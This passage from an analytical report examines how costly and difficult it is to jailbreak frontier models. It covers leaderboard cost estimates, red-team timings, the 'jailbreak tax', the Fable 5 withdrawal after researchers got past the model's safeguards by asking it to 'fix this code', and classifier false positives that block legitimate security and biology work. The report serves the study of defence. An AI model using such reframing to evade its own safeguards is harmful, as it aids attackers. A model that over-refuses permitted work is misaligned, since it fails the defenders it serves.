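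Even the guard model's result depended on the attacker. A second attack program got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured how running all seven safeguards together affects honest users. Based on the safeguards' separate results, they had expected the full set to refuse 60% of the harmless prompts in a test designed to provoke wrong refusals, but it refused 83%.

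## What it costs to jailbreak a model

Most of these experiments measured how often attacks succeed, but an attacker also has to find a working attack and pay for it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that researchers usually allow every attack the same number of queries, although one attack can need orders of magnitude more computation than another, and they propose counting computation instead. Other researchers count the dollars an attacker would spend on model fees, or the hours a skilled person would need. How hard a model seems to jailbreak can depend heavily on whether they count dollars or hours.

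### A test with 1,500 attacks

The most detailed dollar estimates come from FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it tested four companies' leading models in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote most of them because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

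FAR.AI tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests are plainly harmful. The other half are for technical details that have little innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. When the researchers made each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

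Running every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so FAR.AI tested them in three stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it worked on at least four. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, it ran the combinations that were left on all 72 requests in the domain and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

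| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok in at least one domain. But the expert doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. The expert's combinations did well in nearly every domain where random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93).

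A language model graded the answers. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its grades and found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher.

### From tries to dollars

FAR.AI calculated its headline figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini by dividing what it spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. These averages imply that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

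An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, however, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on one idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R

One try costs *c*, which depends on the length of the prompt and answer and on the company's rates. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A share *s* survive, and the attacker tries each of these another 95 times to confirm that it's reliable, for a total of 103 tries. The pool contains *N* candidates, of which *W* should pass both checks, so the attacker has to go through about *N/W* of them to find one that does. *R* corrects for near-duplicates.

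The confirmation step needs so many tries because a jailbreak that works 75% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that works 85% of the time. FAR.AI chose 103 tries so that an attacker would wrongly accept the weaker jailbreak only one time in 20 and correctly accept the stronger one four times in five.

FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for Grok in chemistry costs $102. It doesn't publish the separate inputs, but a reader can roughly reconstruct them. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check and gave every candidate all 103 tries would spend $719. If the check rarely rejects a good jailbreak, the whole saving comes from making fewer tries per candidate, so the average must fall from 103 to about 14.6. About 7% of candidates would then pass the check, since 8 + 0.07 × 95 is about 14.6.

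The price of a try can be estimated too. FAR.AI made at least 40,000 tries on Grok with the random combinations, so $3,700 works out at no more than about nine cents each. At seven cents, the attacker would go through about 100 candidates, counting the correction for near-duplicates:

100 candidates × 14.6 tries × $0.07 ≈ $102

The correction can be large. FAR.AI measures how many techniques two jailbreaks share. If ten equally good jailbreaks each overlap 50% with every other, the formula treats them as only 1.8 distinct jailbreaks and multiplies the cost by 5.5. FAR.AI argues that ten versions of one idea are only slightly easier to find than one. This is debatable, because if one candidate in ten works, someone picking at random needs about ten picks whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Near-duplicates seem to matter more after the company responds, because a single fix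 may stop them all.

The formula also leaves out account closures, which could easily cost more than the tries. The attacker in the chemistry example sends about 1,460 harmful requests. If the provider catches 2% of uses and a new account costs $20, as in the earlier break-even example, replacing accounts would add $584. If the provider caught 20%, it would add over $5,800. A company with weak filters could therefore make Grok-style attacks much more expensive just by watching for people who send hundreds of requests about chemical weapons.

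### Prices by domain

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | none found | none found |

These prices depend on assumptions about the attacker. Grok's median across the five domains is $164, but it would be $129 if the attacker first checked each candidate on a single request, and $925 if the attacker did no check. The order of the models stayed the same under every assumption FAR.AI tried.

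The order of the domains by cost is less stable. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for a Grok jailbreak in the cyber domain and calls cyber Grok's weakest domain. But in the table, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. The correction for near-duplicates may explain the difference if many of the cyber jailbreaks were alike. The statement also says that a $58 attack worked on Grok in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak for biology.

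Biology seems to be better defended. When FAR.AI sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, filters stopped more than 80% before they reached Grok and nearly all before they reached Gemini. Filters stopped under 10% of the radiological and explosives requests for Grok and none for Gemini. Grok had also improved, since ten of the expert's combinations had been universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3.

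Even so, finding none is weaker evidence than it looks, because the automatic grader missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The grader did pass ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so a good one could clear the bar, but the grader may have missed others.

### What "more than $14,200" means

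FAR.AI puts the cost of jailbreaking either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,200 in every domain. This is a statistical bound, not an amount anyone paid. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about three in 1,000, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. FAR.AI uses that maximum rate to calculate a minimum expected cost. A lucky attacker could spend less, and if no combination of these techniques works, an attacker can't succeed with them at any cost.

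The $14,200 bound can't be used to compare the stronger models, because FAR.AI gives the same figure for all 12 combinations of model and domain where it found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. The figure is also the same whether or not the attacker first checks candidates on eight requests. The price per try probably differs between models, so bounds calculated separately for each would presumably differ too. It is safer to read all 12 results as "none found".

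The bound also applies only to attacks that FAR.AI wrote in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies a refusal and changes the prompt in response. FAR.AI left these adaptive attacks for later because each needs its own long search against the live model. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The leaderboard is therefore good at identifying weak safeguards but poor at certifying strong ones. The July results predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

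### Hours of expert work

The UK's AISI uses adaptive attacks. Its red team tries to find a universal jailbreak for a company's model, often before its public release, and records how long this takes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request. The system eventually produced a recipe for a lethal mixture.

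GPT-5.6 did much worse in AISI's tests than in FAR.AI's. According to Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's account, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

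AISI had needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

AISI's six hours of skilled work would cost only about $560 at the rate XBOW used to estimate the cost of building a browser exploit, which was $15,000 a month per person, or about $94 an hour. That excludes computing and the time spent developing the team's tools. Schechter's cost to break depends on the cheapest attacker, so the labour of a team like AISI's is a better guide to GPT-5.5 than FAR.AI's random search would be. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. But few criminals have the experience of people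 who break new models for a living, and a novice might need months or might never succeed.

Jailbreaks took much less time in early 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took 40 times as long to jailbreak for help with biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, gives the times as ten minutes for the first model and seven hours for the second. His team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

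The fortyfold increase supports the prediction that added layers make attacks take more effort, but it comes from one pair of models. AISI's times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 are not evidence that defences have failed to improve, because the first was for biology and the second for cyberattacks, which companies guard less tightly. The team's methods have also improved, so a defence that holds for six hours now may be stronger than one that held for seven in 2025.

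### What the extra hours depend on

A more capable model isn't necessarily much harder to jailbreak. Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to "how much company effort and resource" goes into defences (quoted in Transformer, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*).

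Companies have put much of that effort into biology. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also shows stronger protection for biology, though the gap is smaller. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples but only 80.6% of the dangerous cybersecurity ones. One reason may be that aggressively blocking cybersecurity requests annoys more legitimate customers.

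Defenders can also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI says some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Its automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. At $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks within hours, so a large search by the defender doesn't guarantee that a person who thinks differently will need much time or effort to find one.

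OpenAI also tests its models with attackers that adapt over a conversation. Each attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This reflects a persistent attack better than an average refusal rate does, because the average can look good even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors, while the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement for Astra. Both tests left out the classifiers that protect the public versions.

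### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbreak may not be worth the effort if it makes the model's answers worse. This is hard to measure directly, because researchers would have to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions instead. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke the models, and checked the answers against known solutions. They also reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs so that a model's existing safeguards would block them. To make sure the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they kept only those that the model could solve when the bombs were replaced with things like unicorns.

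They define the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the percentage of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. It covers only the questions that the jailbroken model tries to answer, so refusals don't affect the result. If a model normally solves 90% of the problems and solves 45% when jailbroken, the tax is 50%.

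Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks. One reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while another that was about as good at getting models to answer had almost no effect on accuracy. The study included versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the more capable models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. At the time, a provider therefore had some reason to hope that attackers who got past its safeguards would often receive bad answers.

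That hope had weakened by 2026, when Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less when jailbroken. Many of their jailbreaks disguise the request, and the stronger models could read disguises that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 misread. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The losses they measured are therefore smaller than those an attacker would see using a jailbreak without adjusting it.

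The attack that evaded Anthropic's classifiers most reliably was also among the least damaging to the model's performance. It was automated and adaptive, a kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded the classifier 92–100% of the time, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. Some of the elaborate disguises evaded the classifier more than half the time but reduced the model's performance by about a third. An attacker with the skill to run the automated search can therefore keep nearly all of the model's performance, while someone who copies a complicated prompt may not.

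Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long projects. Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the jailbreaks lowered scores more on those that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. But according to Penligent, the jailbreaks AISI found for GPT-5.6 appeared to preserve its scores on public tests of hacking ability. Those tests also require many steps, so the 40% loss may apply more to clumsy jailbreaks than to good ones.

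OpenAI makes a related argument about narrow jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each one needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI expects the model's performance to fall and the attacker's costs to rise exponentially. Performance may well fall, but costs should rise only in proportion to the number of exchanges, unless a failure forces the attacker to start again. That could happen if the developer closes the attacker's account and the attacker loses their work. An attacker who had to restart after every failure, with a 90% chance of getting through each exchange, would complete 50 in a row only about once in 200 attempts. A universal jailbreak avoids this problem, which is why OpenAI concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks.

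### Weaker substitutes

An attacker who finds the best-defended model too hard to break can use another one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, refused every harmful request when Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, asked directly. They then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, including chemical and biological weapons. The slowest jailbreak took about 150 minutes to develop. The quickest took 15 minutes, because somebody had already posted it on social media for the previous version of the model and it still worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

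DeepSeek can't change copies of its models that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working for as long as people use them. Davies found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

For security work, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that the updated version DeepSeek released in August 2026 refused none of 840 tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software. Each successful task cost half as much as it did with the test's highest-scoring model. Fireworks AI sells access to DeepSeek's model, so it benefits from a favorable comparison, but a count of refusals is hard to exaggerate.

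FAR.AI's own researchers also turned to a weaker target. They had a legitimate purpose and were skilled at breaking closed models, but didn't think it was worth the trouble. Instead, they used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests and lists of what a dangerous answer would contain. They chose open-weight models to rate the requests because the closed models often refused.

The substitutes limit how much an expensive jailbreak is worth. AISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone whose task DeepSeek can handle has no reason to spend even $500 on jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol. The strong safeguards on Sol and Fable 5 mainly protect abilities that cheaper models don't have yet. Grok and Gemini reduce even that protection, because they are much closer to the leading models and FAR.AI broke both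 for a few hundred dollars.

### Bounties, contests and resale

FAR.AI warns that its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. The clearest public prices come from companies that buy jailbreaks for their own models. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in its first bounty programme and up to $35,000 in a later one. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

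A browser bounty usually pays for one flaw, which engineers can confirm and remove. Jailbreak bounties generally pay for jailbreaks that work on many requests, so someone with a narrow one may earn little even if it reveals something dangerous. The company also gets less for its money, because it can't remove the weakness as cleanly. Google pays up to $250,000 for a Chrome exploit chain but excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme.

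A bounty doesn't show what a jailbreak costs to find, either. Under Schechter's scheme, an unclaimed reward is evidence that nobody can find a flaw for less. But AISI's experts are salaried and don't need to claim one, and many skilled people are never invited to private programmes. Contest prizes are even harder to interpret. Anthropic paid $55,000 for its public challenge, in which the more successful participants together spent about 3,700 hours. That is roughly $15 an hour, so most of them must have taken part for the puzzle or the reputation.

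Criminals sell access to models as well as ways around their safeguards. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using customers' stolen credentials to reach AI models on its cloud service, bypass the safeguards and resell the access. The owner of a stolen account pays the model charges, and if the provider closes the account, the attacker loses only the price of another set of credentials. Checking the identity of new customers doesn't help much against an attacker using an existing customer's account.

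This trade only partly resembles the market for browser exploits. Brokers can ask up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit because few people can build one and it may stay secret for years. But the jailbreaks that work on weakly defended models are free. FAR.AI says anyone could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching, and the jailbreak for DeepSeek was on social media.

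A universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would be scarce enough to sell, but a buyer couldn't know whether it would still work next week, because Anthropic can change a classifier at any time. A seller would probably do better by renting out access and replacing the jailbreak whenever it fails. That would be closer to what Microsoft described than to one-off sales at a broker's listed prices. Bounties have put prices on attacks, as predicted, but there is little public evidence yet that private buyers are competing with bounty programs.

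## What has happened to models in public use

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a jailbreak disrupting a model in public use. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it worldwide three days later, after a report of a jailbreak prompted a US government order. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said when it withdrew the model that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, so the case is better evidence of how companies and governments respond to jailbreaks than of what attackers do with them.

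### From release to withdrawal

In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. When the classifiers blocked a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Honest users need to know which model answered them, but attackers can also learn from the notice which of their attempts the classifiers blocked.

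Testers had not found a universal jailbreak by the launch, but Anthropic disclosed at the time that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government hadn't objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. Kahn (2026) describes the method in *‘Fix this code’*, based on an account by Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. The researchers gave Fable 5 code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues, but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Fable 5 had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same request to locate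 flaws. The researchers then manually turned the model's output into scripts that tested the patches. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon called administration officials about the report on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was personally in contact with the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

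Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat.

The order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their software.

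### The government's case and Anthropic's

According to Anthropic, the order didn't explain the national security concern in detail. Most of the government's side of the dispute comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. They said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. One official said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own national security systems were well enough protected. Another source blamed Anthropic for dismissing the jailbreak as isolated, and said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

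This argument is stronger than Amazon's findings alone suggest. Only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. If someone can get past them with three ordinary words within days of release, an official might reasonably doubt that they will hold against a foreign intelligence service with months to work on them. It would then hardly matter that the first flaws anyone found this way were minor.

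Anthropic replied that the researchers hadn't reached any of Mythos's distinctive abilities. It said the vulnerabilities were simple and already known, and that weaker models could find them too. It also said that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, the whole industry would have to stop releasing new models. The history of browsers supports this point, since people kept using Chrome in 2026 while attackers exploited one zero-day after another.

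About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The letter said that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at them than any other model, a claim the government had some reason to believe.

Anthropic's tests can show only what Amazon obtained, not what a persistent attacker might have obtained next. To justify the withdrawal on technical grounds, the government would need evidence that the method, or a similar one, worked on much harder tasks. The report, as Moussouris described it, contained none. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was arguably a better reason for concern than anything Amazon is known to have found.

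Political considerations may also have played a part. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had worsened tensions because the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". This claim also comes from a single unnamed source.

### Whether the new classifier was a patch or a layer

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Tom's Hardware reported that the government's testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before that. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this accurately summarises CAISI's view of the old safeguards, the withdrawal probably didn't improve security much.

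In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

A new layer adds another barrier for the attacker to get past, while a patch closes one known way past an existing barrier. The new classifier was mostly a patch, because Fable 5 already had cybersecurity classifiers and Anthropic improved them to catch the behaviour in one report. The 99% figure covers only the technique in that report. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifiers were weaker against variants, so the figure may well be lower for a reworded version of Amazon's request.

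Moussouris had written in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the site of her company, Luta Security, that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been half right, since Anthropic did block the technique, but the fix caused more false positives in everyday coding. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

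In a list published after the model's return, Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign and says its classifiers aren't meant to block it. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use", and the classifiers block a large fraction of these requests as a safety margin. Amazon's researchers asked for something in the first category and received something in the second. A classifier can't reliably separate the two by reading the request, because finding a flaw is part of fixing it.

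Blocking one technique also left others that still worked. 0DIN, which makes a tool for testing models against known jailbreaks, says it had already found 11 that worked on Fable 5 when access to the model ended. It had found 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. This supports the prediction that more layers make models harder to attack, but the real drop is probably smaller. 0DIN had less time to test Fable 5 than it had planned. It also used a catalogue of known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests are a poor guide to how well a defence resists adaptive attackers.

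### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was about how serious Amazon's finding was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic's draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, is meant to provide one. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
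| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
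| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis concerns skill in hacking. If a jailbroken model reports 50 possible flaws and only an expert can tell which five are real, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. The third axis concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a jailbreak might take an experienced prompter days to get working but then produce attacks that no human expert could match.

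The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the method. For CJS-4 jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

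Software makers commonly grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with bands from "none" to "critical". Its base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what privileges or help from a user it requires, and how much it harms the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. Both scales rate a flaw as more severe when it is easier to exploit. But CVSS has no equivalent of capability gain, because a flaw in a program harms that program's users just as much whether or not other programs have similar flaws.

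The two scales therefore treat the Log4Shell flaw differently. It received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021, and its base score is still 10 because an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. On the jailbreak scale, a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell today scores zero. Because that score depends on what other models and tools can already do, anyone grading a jailbreak has to know the capabilities of every widely available one that month.

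The scales also treat secrecy differently. The CVSS base score assumes that the attacker knows about the flaw. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and would score higher if it leaked. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a developer that relied on the score might be slow to fix a jailbreak that a criminal could find independently.

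When the draft is applied to Amazon's report, the result depends heavily on the first axis, capability gain. The method was about as easy to use as a jailbreak can be, and it was fully public once the press printed the three words. But Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything in the report. If that means a capability gain of zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline is a CJS-0. If an official thought the gain was even slightly above zero, the other scores would count and the level could be considerably higher. A common scale wouldn't have settled the disagreement, but both sides would have known what they needed to test.

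### Public claims of a jailbreak

Amazon reported its findings privately, but others made theirs public. Shortly after the June release, a pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 by using several AI agents to write prompts. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safeguards. Anthropic and Axios, which were in a better position to know, both trace the order to Amazon's report, although 0DIN thought Pliny's claim was what had alarmed the government.

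On 30 June Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In July Pliny claimed to have one but withheld the method. That may have been responsible, since publishing it would also have helped criminals, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Pliny had a single method that worked on most requests or a collection of narrow ones. To find out, they would need to try the same method on harmful tasks that Pliny hadn't chosen. Someone who claims to have broken a browser can prove it much more simply, by starting the calculator on a judge's computer without explaining how.

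Pliny's next widely reported success was obtaining a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's next version, Fable 5.1, was "cracked" within hours of its release in September and that Pliny published its system prompt. The text ran to more than 275,000 characters, about ten times as long as the version Anthropic had published itself. It described 46 tools and included a rule against drawing Sonic the Hedgehog.

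Anthropic doesn't count getting a model to reveal its instructions as a cybersecurity risk and doesn't try to prevent it. The instructions might help someone plan an attack, but revealing them isn't evidence that the model will help with a cyberattack. An incident in which the press says a model was "cracked" therefore can't be counted as a jailbreak without checking what the attacker obtained.

### Keeping records and vetting users

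Because Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic, it has some chance of finding a method that Pliny doesn't explain. It can also search these records for attacks that no single request would reveal, such as a project split into dozens of innocent-looking questions. The company says that it doesn't train new models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

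The policy also applies to business customers, including those who reach the models through another company's cloud service. Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called the retention policy "onerous" and listed it among the complaints that Claude Opus 5, a later and less capable model, addressed. Some customers will presumably choose the weaker model so that their data isn't kept. That costs Anthropic some business but doesn't weaken its defences, because those customers no longer have access to the abilities it is guarding.

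Account bans use these records, but they work better if the provider knows who its users are. The June order showed how little Anthropic knew about most of its users. It could have kept Fable 5 running for American users if it had been able to verify nationality. But nationality isn't a good guide to whether someone intends harm, and an American criminal would have passed the check.

Trusted-access programmes check whether a user has a professional reason to need a dangerous ability, which is a more relevant test. Anthropic removes only the safeguards that would block the user's work. Members of its planned biology programme, for example, were to get Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Chrome's designers followed the same principle when they gave the renderer only the privileges it needed to draw a page.

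A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. The group that Microsoft sued still had to get past the models' safeguards after stealing credentials, but a thief with a trusted biologist's credentials would find the biology safeguards already off. A provider that relies on vetting therefore has to watch for sudden changes in how trusted users behave, which is another use for retained data.

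### False positives at scale

Vetting is attractive largely because safeguards applied to everyone block so many harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a billion requests, one in a million of which is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. The classifier's rates are assumptions, but they're close to Anthropic's refusal rate and OpenAI's catch rate for biology in the tests described earlier.

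| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | about 500,000 |
| Allowed | 50 | about 999.5 million |

The classifier makes the right decision on 99.95% of requests, but only about one blocked request in 527 is harmful because there are a million harmless requests for every harmful one. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from one in 2,000 to about one in a million.

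For the same reason, making the classifier stricter blocks many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose a wider safety margin raised the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%, but also raised the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. The classifier would then stop 40 more harmful requests and wrongly block another 4.5 million harmless ones, or 112,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worthwhile if each stopped request would have provided serious help with a biological weapon, but clearly not if each would have produced only a slightly better phishing email.

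The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which nobody outside the providers can measure well. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the original classifier would correctly block 95,000 requests, about one in six of all those it blocked. A provider can therefore justify stricter rules where misuse is more common.

Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false positives when it launched Fable 5. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, which could mean up to 50 million fallbacks in a billion sessions. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the example, because one session may contain dozens of requests and Anthropic intended some of the fallbacks. But it helps explain why complaints began immediately. The security professionals' open letter said the safeguards' aggressiveness had been "the source of humor in the cyber community" on launch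 day.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 would hardly matter to someone checking a recipe or a paragraph of history, but the classifiers were blocking requests from security engineers and biologists, who got the weaker model for the work that had made Fable 5 interesting to them. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris argued on Luta Security's site that models which limit themselves are more dangerous than models with no guardrails, because attackers can use something else. She said that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models during the withdrawal. Her argument is too sweeping, since it assumes that the alternatives are as good as the guarded model, but she is right that false positives mainly affect defenders.

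### Looking at accounts instead of requests

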